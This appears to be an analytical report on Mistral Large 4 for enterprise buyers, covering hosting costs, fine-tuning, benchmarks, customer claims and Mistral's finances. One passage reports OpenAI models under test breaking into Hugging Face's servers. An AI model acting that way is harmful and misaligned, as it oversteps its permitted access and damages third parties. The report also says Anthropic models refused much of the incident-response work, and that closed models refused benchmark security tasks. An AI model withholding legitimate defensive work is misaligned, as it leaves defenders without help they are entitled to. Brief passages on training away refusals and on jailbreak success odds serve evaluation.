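The server uses the remaining memory for conversations in progress. For each token, it stores intermediate results that the model reuses to produce later tokens. If these take 100 KB per token, four B200s could hold 1.3 million tokens, enough for 26 conversations of 50,000 tokens or one of the million tokens that Mistral advertises. Eight B300s with 8-bit weights could hold 250 of the shorter conversations.

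Published requirements fit these calculations. The compressed version runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cornelißen reports that the standard version needs eight B300s, citing the documentation for SGLang, a free program for running models. Eight B300s could hold the weights at 8 bits, or at 16 bits with about 0.2 TB to spare, so this requirement doesn't show which the standard version uses.

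Many companies bought H100s a few years ago. According to Mistral, the NVFP4 version of Large 3 fits on one H100 server. With Large 4, an eight-GPU H100 server would have room for only about ten conversations of 50,000 tokens at once, even if the software can use NVFP4 weights efficiently on these older chips. A bank with such servers would probably have to buy new ones or connect two of the ones it has.

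### When running the model costs less than the API

Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens through its API. A bank that uses three input tokens for every output token therefore pays an average of $1.05 per million tokens.

The price of a server depends on the supplier and the length of the contract. If a bank pays $5 an hour for each GPU, a server with eight B300s costs $40 an hour. To match Mistral's price of $1.05 per million tokens, the server has to process about 38 million tokens an hour. That is about 10,600 tokens a second, of which 2,600 are output.

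The analysis firm Artificial Analysis measured Large 4 at 161 output tokens per second, according to Cornelißen. At that speed, the bank's server would have to generate about 16 answers at once, around the clock. A server with eight modern GPUs can probably do that, so self-hosting could save money if the bank had enough work for it.

The bank also needs engineers. If three engineers cost $200,000 each a year, they add about $68 for every hour of the year. The bank also probably uses the model less in the evening, when most of its employees have gone home.

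| What the bank pays for | When it uses the server | Tokens needed per hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | All the time | 38 million |
| Server only | 50 hours a week | 128 million |
| Server and three engineers | All the time | 103 million |
| Server and three engineers | 50 hours a week | 347 million |

The last figure is probably more than one server could process. A bank with ten servers would do better, because it wouldn't need ten times as many engineers. It could also use the servers at night for jobs such as sorting documents.

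One server and the engineers to run it cost about $950,000 a year, so a bank saves money by running the model itself only if it would pay Mistral more than that for the same work. At Mistral's price of 0.91 cents for each 10,000-token contract, the bank would have to summarise about 104 million contracts a year to break even. A large banking group might do that much work across all its uses of AI, but few single applications would.

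The API is cheaper for agents than its average price implies, because with prompt caching Mistral charges only $0.07 per million tokens for input it has already processed. The payment agent that made 20 tool calls sent 525,000 input tokens, of which only 45,000 were new. If caching worked every time, the input would cost 6.5 cents instead of 37. The bank's own server can also reuse text, which could let it handle more work but wouldn't change its hourly cost.

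Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* similarly found that self-hosting Large 3 usually costs more per token than using Mistral's API. Spheron rents out GPUs and would benefit from the opposite answer, which makes this finding more believable. The article is less reliable on other points, since it wrongly says Medium 3.5 has no open weights.

Prices can also change after a bank has bought its machines. Mistral's list price at the start of the October preview was $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output, an average of $2.07 at the same ratio. At that price, the $40 server would have broken even at 19 million tokens an hour. Three weeks later Mistral cut the price, and the break-even point doubled. If Mistral instead raised its prices, a bank with its own server would have some protection.

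For most companies, cost is a weak reason to run Large 4 themselves, and privacy is a better one. Dotson notes in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (2026) that companies running the model behind their own firewall can use sensitive data without exposing it to a cloud provider. A bank might reasonably pay several hundred thousand dollars more a year for that privacy, or for a model that keeps working if Mistral's service fails. Some banks may prefer to use the API for ordinary work and keep a small server for their most sensitive cases.

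### Adapting the model

The licence lets a bank fine-tune Large 4, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. This works best for behaviour that rarely needs to change. For example, a bank could train the model on 20,000 payment reviews that its analysts had corrected, so that it writes reviews the same way. Fine-tuning would be a poor way to teach it the current sanctions list, because the list changes often and an agent can look it up.

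Changing every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the corrections and running averages along with the weights. Large 4 would need 16.8 TB of memory, which would take at least 59 B300 GPUs, or eight servers in practice.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer contains a table of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, or 64 million. LoRA adds two narrow tables, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000. Their product is a correction to the whole original table, but together they contain only 256,000 numbers, 0.4% of the original. The bank stores the added tables, called an adapter, in a separate file.

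Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Maier warns that anyone can deliberately train away the refusals in an open-weight model. A bank could also do this by accident if it trained the model on thousands of examples in which the model always does what the user asks. The bank should repeat its safety tests after each round of training, because Mistral's results apply only to the version that Mistral tested.

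### Forge, and what a customer keeps

A bank without engineers who can do this work can pay Mistral for it. Mistral's *#1 in Sovereign AI* describes the two products with the phrase "Customize with Forge, deploy with Studio". Mistral has deprecated, and no longer actively supports, the API that let developers fine-tune its hosted models themselves. Customers who want an adapted model therefore have to choose mainly between Forge and training the open weights themselves.

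In Mistral's announcement of the weights, the American consulting firm Booz Allen says it wants to tailor Large 4 to clients with strict rules about where their data stays. The need is plausible, but the firm gives no example of a model it has adapted and no measure of any improvement.

If a bank's own engineers trained Large 4 further, the bank has the resulting files and may keep using them under the public licence after it leaves Mistral. If Mistral trained a private version for the bank through Forge, the bank's rights depend on its contract.

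If Forge produces an adapter, the bank can use it only with the exact model it modifies. If that model is Large 4, the bank can download the weights and keep using the adapter. But if Mistral started from a model it doesn't publish, such as the less restricted version of Large 4 that it reserves for vetted security partners, the bank could leave with a file it can't use. The contract should therefore name the underlying model and give the bank the right to run both the model and the adapter after the contract ends.

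The bank should also keep the training examples in the form that Mistral used, along with its test cases. An adapter for Large 4 won't fit its successor or another company's model, but the bank can use the 20,000 corrected reviews to train either one.

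## How well it works: benchmarks and customer reports

Tests of Mistral Large 4, tests of systems built on Studio, and customers' reports are the available evidence on how good the model is before a customer adapts it and whether Studio helps it do useful work.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Whether Large 4 does better than other models on the same tasks | How it does with a customer's own data, tools and instructions |
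| Tests of systems built on Studio | Whether Mistral's software improves the results | Whether a company with different documents would gain as much |
| Customers' reports | Whether a company finds the software useful in real work | What would have happened without it, and how often it makes mistakes |

### Coding

Mistral promotes Large 4 mainly for programming and security. When it announced the weights, it compared the model with other open models on three coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method.

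| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Large 4 | Closest open rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change an open-source project's code well enough that its maintainers would accept the change | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Complete whole software engineering tasks | 48% | GLM-5.3, about level |

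The FrontierCode scores are low partly because the marking is strict. A change scores zero if it fails even one compulsory check, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Large 4's leads are very small. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, so 0.4 points is about half a task. Artificial Analysis uses 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench, so one point is less than a task. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 narrowly beats all other open models on the Coding Agent Index, but Mistral's own announcement describes it as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3. That description fits all three results, which show that Large 4 has caught up with the best open models at coding but hasn't clearly passed them. The FrontierCode result is perhaps the most reassuring, because the tasks are private and developers can't easily train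 a model on them.

The improvement since the preview is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral says three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, or from about 19 solved tasks to 27, while reducing its output by 30%.

The gain seems to have been narrow, though. Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, into a general Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives scores of 25 for the preview and 26 for the released model. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so a 13-point gain there would add 1.3 points, which could account for the entire rise.

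The Coding Agent Index even appears to have fallen. Mistral reported 49.8% for the preview, the average of its results on three benchmarks. If Terminal-Bench rose to 41% and the other two stayed the same, the average would now be 54%, yet Mistral reports 48%. Artificial Analysis ran the earlier tests privately before launching its new testing software and may have changed the index in the meantime, so the two figures don't reliably show a trend.

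### Tokens and cost per task

Mistral has a stronger case on efficiency. On the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. With the same mix of input and output tokens, a customer could pay almost 1.9 times as much per token for Large 4 before a task cost more than it would with GLM-5.3.

Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis found comparable open models could do a task for less than a quarter of what the preview cost. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of inference the preview's biggest flaw. Mistral has since roughly halved its list prices and made the high reasoning setting 50% more efficient, according to Stanciuc, so the cost disadvantage is probably much smaller now.

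Customers can save more by choosing the medium setting, which lowers Large 4's Intelligence Index score from 26 to 23. At that setting, Large 4 still takes an average of 14.8 minutes per task, compared with 4.6 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The difference hardly matters for an overnight job, but an employee waiting for an answer would notice it.

### What human graders preferred

Code can pass a benchmark's automatic tests and still be hard to read, so Mistral also had the data company Surge run blind comparisons. Graders saw two models' answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote which.

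| Opponent | Graders preferred Large 4 | Graders preferred the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 78% |

Large 4 does better in these results than on the benchmarks, at least against open models. Their reliability depends on the number of requests, which Mistral doesn't give in its chart. With 200 requests, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the lead over DeepSeek could be luck. With 1,000, it would be about three points, and the lead would be real. The leads over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would be convincing in both cases.

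The loss to Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, would too. In Surge's earlier test, which had a similar result, professional annotators gave the preview 3.74 out of 5, slightly above GLM-5.3 at 3.60 and well below Claude Opus 5 at 4.22.

### The claim to lead in defensive security

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Fortune that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's announcement of the weights also says the model leads in defensive security, but a chart in the same announcement shows two other open models scoring higher on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index.

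| Open model | Cyber Index |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% |

The index measures how well a model finds security flaws in code, proves they are real, and repairs them without breaking anything else. Those tasks are a good description of defensive security, so Mistral's claim to lead is wrong by the broadest measure it cites.

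Mistral could instead cite CyberGym-E2E, one part of the index, in which models find, reproduce and repair memory errors in real open-source programs. According to Stanciuc, Large 4 scored 79%, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 76%, which makes it joint first on this one part. Mistral made a more defensible claim in October, that the preview was among the top five models on the Cyber Index and well ahead of open models from outside China.

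The preview scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, "the highest of any model", but Mistral says that leading closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the work. Maier therefore calls the result partly a measure of refusal policy. The score does not show whether Large 4 would beat those models if they attempted the tasks.

Refusals are still a problem for someone defending a system. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but Nolan reports that these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. The incident supports Mistral's argument for using open models in security, though a bank could equally take it as a reason to choose Z.ai's.

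The consulting firm Booz Allen tested Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It says the model matched other leading models on recall, the share of real flaws found. A model can achieve high recall by flagging almost everything, so a security team would also want to know how many warnings were false.

### Refusing malicious requests

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. The preview refused about 95%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

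The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The first two consist mainly of harmful requests to a chatbot. AgentHarm tests whether an agent with tools will carry out a harmful task, which is closer to how people would use Large 4 in Studio. An average can hide a weak result on one of the three, so the AgentHarm score alone would be more useful to a bank.

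A model that answers 3.4% of malicious requests may still be useful to an attacker who keeps trying. If each rewording had an independent 3.4% chance of success, someone who tried 20 would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next, but attackers also choose wordings that are more likely to work than random ones.

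Mistral says Large 4 handles legitimate security work without unnecessary refusals, and its score on CyberGym-E2E supports this. But a model could score 100% on the malicious requests by refusing everything, so a bank would still want to know how often Large 4 refuses requests from the bank's security team.

Finally, as Maier notes, none of the three tests measures how easily someone with the weights could train the refusals away.

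### Behind the Chinese leaders and the closed models

When Mistral opened the preview of Mistral Large 4, Artificial Analysis gave the model 38 points on its Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) called it the best model from outside the United States and China, but placed it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

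Three weeks later, Mistral Large 4's score fell from 38 to 25 when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index on 27 October. The model had not changed, but 60% of the evaluations in the new version are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French site ActuIA, reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

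Developers of open models may have trained them, deliberately or not, on material that resembled the old public questions. Or the new index may contain more of the long, difficult tasks at which closed models do better. Large 4 fell by about as much as its open rivals, so there is no sign that Mistral did anything unusual. The new scores are probably a better guide for a bank than the old ones, because the bank's own cases are also private.

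Maier calls Large 4 "mid-pack". Its score of 26 after release puts it tenth of the 23 models in the comparison he cites. Mistral concedes in its description of the model that Large 4 trails the leading Chinese open models. "Mid-pack" is fair for general ability but too harsh for coding, where Large 4 is level with the best open models.

Large 4 trails closed models by much more. It is 32 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench, or about 40 of the 66 tasks, compared with 27 for Large 4. LeMagIT had concluded from the preview that Mistral could not compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the extra training has not changed that.

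How much a customer loses by using the weaker model depends on the task. If both models can read the total from an invoice, the more expensive one adds nothing. The gap matters more for an agent that has to plan a long investigation, because it may need to make 20 good decisions in a row. A model that makes each decision correctly 99% of the time would complete 82% of such investigations without an error, compared with 44% for a model that is correct 96% of the time.

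### Office, finance and document work

Few of a bank's employees repair open-source software. Three parts of the Intelligence Index are closer to what most of them do:

- In AA-Briefcase, the model works through 91 office tasks and produces files. The scoring covers the quality of the analysis and presentation as well as whether the model completed the task.
- In AutomationBench-AA, it carries out 657 tasks in business software. It gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule along the way, even if it achieves the goal.
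- In GDP.pdf, it answers 100 questions about long documents. An answer has to meet every requirement to count.

Together, these three tests make up a quarter of the index, the same share as science. GDP.pdf counts for 5%, so a model that doubled its score there from 20% to 40% would gain only one point overall. A bank should therefore check their separate results before giving much weight to the total.

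Mistral says Large 4 is the best open model for finance and law, and lists Finance Agent and Harvey's Legal Agent among its evaluations. This may be true, but Mistral says the same about cybersecurity, where the preview only tied with GLM-5.3 Flash on the Cyber Index. A bank that is also considering closed models needs to know how far Large 4 trails them in finance.

Mistral claims that Large 4 beats closed models at visual grounding, the ability to locate things in an image, which could help with scanned forms. On the Dense 200 test, Large 4 scored 42% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, a difference that Maier rightly says means little.

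### Testing Studio as well as the model

A company that buys Studio pays for the software around the model, and model benchmarks can't show whether that software is worth the money. Mistral's test of Agentic Search is more relevant because it measured a large improvement from the search tools. But the test used GLM-5.2 and Medium 3.5, so it can't show how well Large 4 would work with those tools.

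The coding scores may not carry over to Studio, because the testers ran the model in other harnesses. GLM-5.2's results on Treasury bulletins differed by about ten points between two harnesses, more than most of the gaps between Large 4 and its open rivals.

A better test would run Large 4 on the same few hundred business tasks in Studio and in a free harness, and compare errors, time and cost. If the results were about the same, a customer with good engineers would have little reason to pay for Studio's agents to get better quality, though it might still want the approvals and traces.

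### What customers say they gained

The most specific customer report is from the shipping company CMA CGM. Its vice-president for AI, Julien Smadja, says in Mistral's November announcement that each new process the shipping company automates on Studio is "production-ready in weeks rather than months".

This is useful evidence because CMA CGM has built several systems, including the one for cargo release, and can compare them with its earlier projects. But Smadja doesn't name an earlier project, so readers can't tell whether the new ones are similar in size. Some of the speed may also come from Mistral's engineers, who helped build the systems, or from reusing connections to company systems that the first project had to create. A customer that bought Studio without the engineers' help might still need months.

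Smadja's comparison also covers only how long a system takes to build. He gives no error rate or cost, and a process that is ready in three weeks could still release the wrong container. Since the announcement appeared only a week after the weights of Large 4, most of his experience must be with earlier models and the earlier version of Studio. He expects the new version to let CMA CGM's own teams do more of the building.

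In April, Mistral AI said that checking a new bank customer's identity and background by hand takes an analyst hours, while a workflow completes the review in minutes. The analyst still has to read the result, so the bank saves less time than this comparison suggests. If the manual check takes three hours and the analyst needs 40 minutes to verify the workflow's report, the bank saves two hours and 20 minutes. Mistral named no customer for this example and didn't say how often the workflow missed a match on a sanctions list, which could cost a bank far more than the analyst's time.

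### Mistral's own savings

Mistral also uses Studio itself. The company says its workflow for sorting product feedback saves about 35 hours a week, and its agent for investigating technical alarms saves hundreds of hours a month. Thirty-five hours is the standard working week in France, so the feedback workflow would replace the work of about one full-time employee.

The actual time saved depends on what staff did before. Suppose the workflow sorts 700 comments a week, which would take a person 35 hours at three minutes each. If the product team used to read only 200 of them, the workflow saves the team ten hours. Sorting the other 500 may well be valuable, but it doesn't free any of the team's time because nobody did that work before.

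Errors matter more for the alarms. If the agent investigates 600 alarms a month and saves 30 minutes on each, it saves 300 hours. But if one report in ten sends an engineer after the wrong cause for two hours, the company loses 120 of those hours. The model would be cheap by comparison. Input for the earlier example with 20 tool calls cost about 37 cents, and at that price 600 investigations would cost about $220. The larger expense would be the engineers who build and maintain the agent, and Mistral's figures don't include their time.

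Mistral also has advantages most customers lack, since its staff wrote Studio and can fix it when something goes wrong. CMA CGM could provide more persuasive evidence by publishing the staff hours per shipment before and after it automated cargo release, the share of shipments that still need a person, and the number of containers the workflow wrongly released or held.

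## How Mistral earns money from enterprises

The shipping group CMA CGM buys software, engineering help and computing capacity from Mistral, which charges for each on a different basis. CMA CGM's cargo-release system runs on Studio, and Mistral's engineers helped to build the system. In August 2026, the group committed to buy the computing capacity, most of which Mistral has yet to build.

| What Mistral sells | What the customer pays for | Price |
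|---|---|---|
| Inference | Mostly tokens | Published |
| Pro and Team plans for Vibe and Studio | A monthly subscription | $14.99 for Pro, $24.99 per user for Team |
| Enterprise plan | More features, support and service commitments | Negotiated |
| Customisation through Forge | A model adapted to the customer's data | Negotiated |
| Engineers | A team that works with the customer | Private quote |
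| Self-hosted Studio | A licence and support | Negotiated |
| Computing capacity | Reserved GPUs, often for several years | Negotiated |

### What a company can buy online

One plan covers Vibe, Studio and the API, according to Mistral's *Subscription*. New accounts start in a free mode with access to Studio and limited use of Vibe. The dollar prices for paid plans in Mistral's *Pricing* exclude tax. In May heise online reported prices of €17.99 for Pro and €29.99 for Team. These match the dollar figures plus 20% French VAT, so Mistral probably charges the same number in both currencies before tax. A Team plan for 200 employees costs about $60,000 a year.

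Each plan includes a monthly usage allowance that Studio, the API and Vibe's coding tools share. Once it runs out, the customer uses prepaid credits if it has turned on the pay-as-you-go option. Otherwise, usage can stop until the next billing period. A few programmers who use Vibe heavily could therefore exhaust the allowance that a Studio workflow needs.

Mistral charges for most models by the token, but for document reading by the thousand pages, for speech by the minute and for tools such as web search by the call. Its largest model, Large 4, is cheaper than Medium 3.5, whose price heise online gave as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Those prices are more than twice what Mistral now charges for input to Large 4 and more than three times what it charges for output.

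The questions and answers in *Pricing* could mislead buyers. The price listed there for "Mistral Large", $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output, is for Large 3. Mistral also states that commercial deployments of open-weight models such as Mistral 7B require a licence from the company. This is wrong for Mistral 7B, whose Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, so a company that relied on the statement might pay for a right it already has.

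### What needs a sales contract

Developers can deploy agents on the cheaper plans, but a company needs an Enterprise contract for traces, evaluations, audit logs, single sign-on (which lets employees use their existing company login), custom models and private deployments. A start-up could manage without most of these, but a bank's security department would probably insist on traces and audit logs, so in practice a bank has to negotiate an Enterprise contract.

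Mistral offers a dedicated version that falls between the shared cloud service and a self-hosted installation. Mistral owns and runs the machines, but it keeps the customer's data virtually isolated from other customers' data and connects through a private network. Customers share the GPUs unless they arrange for their own.

A company that needs reliable inference can also pay for the Priority Tier, which Mistral opened as a public preview in August. It comes with custom limits on how many requests a customer may send and a commitment to 99.9% uptime, according to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*. That commitment allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year.

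When Mistral launched Studio in October 2025, customers had to contact the company to get the new enterprise features, but any developer could use the older tools under the new name. TestingCatalog reported that the full platform began as a private beta for selected enterprises. Mistral also updated the console open to all developers, but the update mostly repackaged existing functions, and Mistral had marked the new sections for observing and evaluating AI systems "Coming Soon". Access is divided in much the same way today.

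### Engineers and consulting firms

Many companies have no staff who could turn a model into a working cargo-release system, so Mistral sells them a team of its own engineers. AWS's *Mistral AI Enterprise Suite*, a listing in Amazon's marketplace for business software, calls this team an Embedded AI Lab. The team helps the customer choose and define a project, builds it with Studio and Mistral's models, connects it to the customer's systems and monitors the results. It then trains the customer's staff to take over. The engineers start within the first six months of the contract, so a buyer in a hurry may want a start date in writing.

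Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, an investor research report, dates Mistral's emphasis on this sort of work to after December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek began to release open models that were cheaper and better than Mistral's. According to Sacra, Mistral then moved from competing mainly on its models to selling private deployments, tools and help with using them. That motive seems plausible, though Mistral was already selling to large companies before then.

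Mistral would find it hard to keep adding engineers as it gains customers. If each of 125 customers needed a team of five, Mistral would have to employ 625 people for this work alone. The consulting firms that build on Studio for their own clients, such as Accenture, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services, already have very many developers. Accenture appears to have set up a business group for its work with Mistral, judging by the job title of the executive Mistral quotes in its November announcement. Tata Consultancy Services calls itself one of the first global firms of its kind to invest in Mistral's products.

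In such a project the consulting firm presumably keeps the fees for its developers' time, while Mistral earns from Studio and inference. Mistral earns less from each client than it would if its own engineers did the work, but it can reach clients it has no staff to serve. But these firms also build on rival models, and could steer a client towards one of them if that made the project easier or more profitable.

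### The form of the main contracts

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, published in September 2026, reports that the company has more than 125 large corporate customers and operates in 20 countries. Its relationships with those customers differ a great deal.

| Customer | What is known of the relationship |
|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | Runs Studio on its own infrastructure; its corporate and investment bank is also a shareholder |
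| ASML | Uses Mistral's AI; led the 2025 funding round; has committed to buy computing capacity |
| CMA CGM | Built systems on Studio with Mistral's engineers; has committed to buy computing capacity |
| Capgemini | Builds on Studio for clients; has committed to buy computing capacity |
| HSBC | Mistral names it as a customer without giving terms |
| Luxembourg | Signed a partnership with Mistral in June 2025; invested in September 2026 |
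| Microsoft | Offers Mistral's models to its own customers; will use Mistral's GPUs |

Luxembourg's agreement involves the prime minister and the ministries for defence, digitalisation and research, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. Mistral names other public bodies, including the European Patent Office and HTX, Singapore's public-safety technology agency. It also advertises that "NATO and 20+ national government entities trust Mistral". "Trust" could describe a contract worth tens of millions of euros or a trial with a few dozen users, so a buyer can infer little from the number about how much governments spend.

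The orders are also harder to interpret because some customers are shareholders. ASML may have ordered capacity because it needs it, and as a large shareholder it probably knows Mistral better than most buyers do, but it also gains if Mistral succeeds. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* points out that an order from an investor reveals less about the wider market than an order from a buyer with no stake in the company.

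### Revenue

Mistral's latest published revenue figure is from February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, chief executive Arthur Mensch told the Financial Times that the company's annualised revenue was over $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this figure is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, so Mistral had taken in about $33 million in one month but had not yet earned $400 million in any year.

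The same caution applies to the company's target. In Davos on 22 January, Mensch said "We should cross a billion by the end of the year". A news report reposted by climateerinvest (2026) took this to mean revenue of more than €1 billion in 2026, while The Decoder described the goal as $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. If monthly sales rose steadily from $33 million in January to $83 million in December, Mistral would reach the recurring-revenue target with only about $700 million of revenue for the year. The Decoder's interpretation fits the phrase "by the end of the year" better.

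None of these figures breaks down revenue by product. Subscriptions alone can't easily account for it, because Mistral would need about 2.2 million people on the Pro plan to earn $400 million a year. If all the money came from its 100 or so enterprise customers at the time, they would pay an average of $4 million each. The true average must be lower, since Mistral also earns money from subscribers and small developers, but large contracts probably provide most of the revenue. An investor would want to know how much of that pays for software and how much for engineers' time, because software costs little to sell a second time.

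### Funding and valuation

On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. That valuation includes the new cash, so the new shares amount to roughly 14% of the company. A year earlier Mistral had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion.

Samsung Electronics led the latest funding round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, highlights one of the two co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up this fund of about €5 billion so that large European technology companies need not raise money abroad. Public money therefore helps finance a company that also sells to governments. Some of the investors are not European, including Samsung, which is South Korean, and the American companies NVIDIA and BlackRock.

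A valuation of €21 billion is about $25 billion at the exchange rate in the January news report, or 63 times the annualised revenue that Mensch gave in February. The multiple would fall to 25 if annualised revenue reached $1 billion. Sacra calculated a multiple of about 34 for Mistral in January, and 25 for OpenAI based on its 2025 revenue. Investors are evidently paying for future growth, and for data centres as well as software.

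### Data centres

Mistral launched its computing business, Mistral Compute, in June 2025. Its 40-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, has been training models since early 2026, according to VentureBeat. In May Mistral announced a second site nearby, at Les Ulis, with 10 megawatts for inference, and it plans another in Borlänge, Sweden. PYMNTS put the planned investment in Sweden at $1.4 billion.

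The Next Web describes a 44-megawatt site south of Paris, for which Mistral borrowed $830 million, and separately lists a 40-megawatt cluster in the Paris region. These are probably the same site, so adding their capacities could count it twice. The Next Web places the cluster in a facility run by Eclairion, which VentureBeat names as Mistral's partner at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

Mistral wants about 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and up to one gigawatt by 2030. Mensch has estimated that a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion, so 200 megawatts would cost about $10 billion. The September round of about $3.6 billion would pay for only about 72 megawatts even if Mistral spent all of it on capacity, and it intends to spend some on research and sales. In January, Mensch expected the company to spend about as much on chips and infrastructure in 2026 as it took in, which would leave none of that income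 for salaries.

To cover the gap, Mistral sells computing capacity it hasn't built yet. In August it introduced European Compute Units, which give companies access to this future capacity in return for a financial commitment of several years. The first five buyers were ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, told European Business Magazine that the buyers committed for around five years with no early exit. Mistral hasn't published the amount of capacity, the price or the delivery dates, so outsiders can't tell how large these orders are.

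Microsoft's commitment may be bigger. In a joint press release with Mistral, carried by AAP, Microsoft describes a "multibillion dollar commitment" to use Mistral's GPUs in Europe for its own cloud and AI services. If that means $2 billion over five years, Mistral would receive $400 million a year, as much as its annualised revenue in February. Mistral could soon earn more from renting out chips than from its models and software. Renting out chips would also be less profitable than selling software, since Mistral has to pay for the chips, the electricity and the interest on its loans.

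The data centres let customers such as banks keep inference in Europe with a European operator and reserve GPUs without buying or maintaining them. Mistral is also taking its combination of models and computing abroad. In August, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, for customers in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East.

But a five-year contract with no exit is hard to reconcile with the promise in Mistral's funding announcement that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". Buyers may run other developers' open models on Mistral's machines, so they aren't tied to Mistral's own models. They would still be bound by the contract if the computing capacity arrived late, which is quite likely because data centres across Europe are waiting for connections to the electricity grid. A buyer should ask for compensation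 if the capacity isn't ready on time, and for the right to resell what it doesn't need.

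## Does releasing the weights help Mistral's enterprise business?

A company that reserves Mistral's GPUs for five years can run any open model on them, including Mistral Large 4, which is free. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thinks the free models help sell everything else. He told a conference in Singapore that Mistral wanted companies and governments to control their AI without outside dependencies. "The natural way of doing that was to release open source models," he said, according to Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI*.

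For this to work as a business, five things have to be true:

1. Open weights win customers who refuse to depend on a closed vendor.
2. Running and adapting the model is hard enough that many of them will pay for help.
3. They will pay Mistral, and not another host or consulting firm.
4. Studio keeps them paying, although they could take the model elsewhere.
5. The income can fund the next model.

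The evidence is fairly good for the first two and weaker for the other three.

### Customers who won't depend on a closed vendor

In July 2026, Mensch wrote on LinkedIn that closed providers were gaining "immense leverage" over their customers. He argued that when a company connects a model to its internal information, the provider sees that information and learns from it. He added that some providers have a history of going after their most successful customers. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out that he gave no evidence that providers use customers' information to pick targets.

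The wider worry is that a supplier may become a competitor. In 2025, for example, Anthropic cut the coding start-up Windsurf off from its models while building its own coding product, Claude Code. If Windsurf had relied on a model running on its own machines, no supplier could have cut it off.

Some customers seem to choose Mistral because it releases its weights. Its agreement with the Saudi company HUMAIN is worth hundreds of millions of euros, and Mistral says the offer includes models that customers can adapt and own "on open weights". Open Math OS, a research workspace for mathematicians and AI agents, accepts only open models and added Large 4 within two weeks of its release, according to Maier. But Open Math OS may well pay Mistral nothing.

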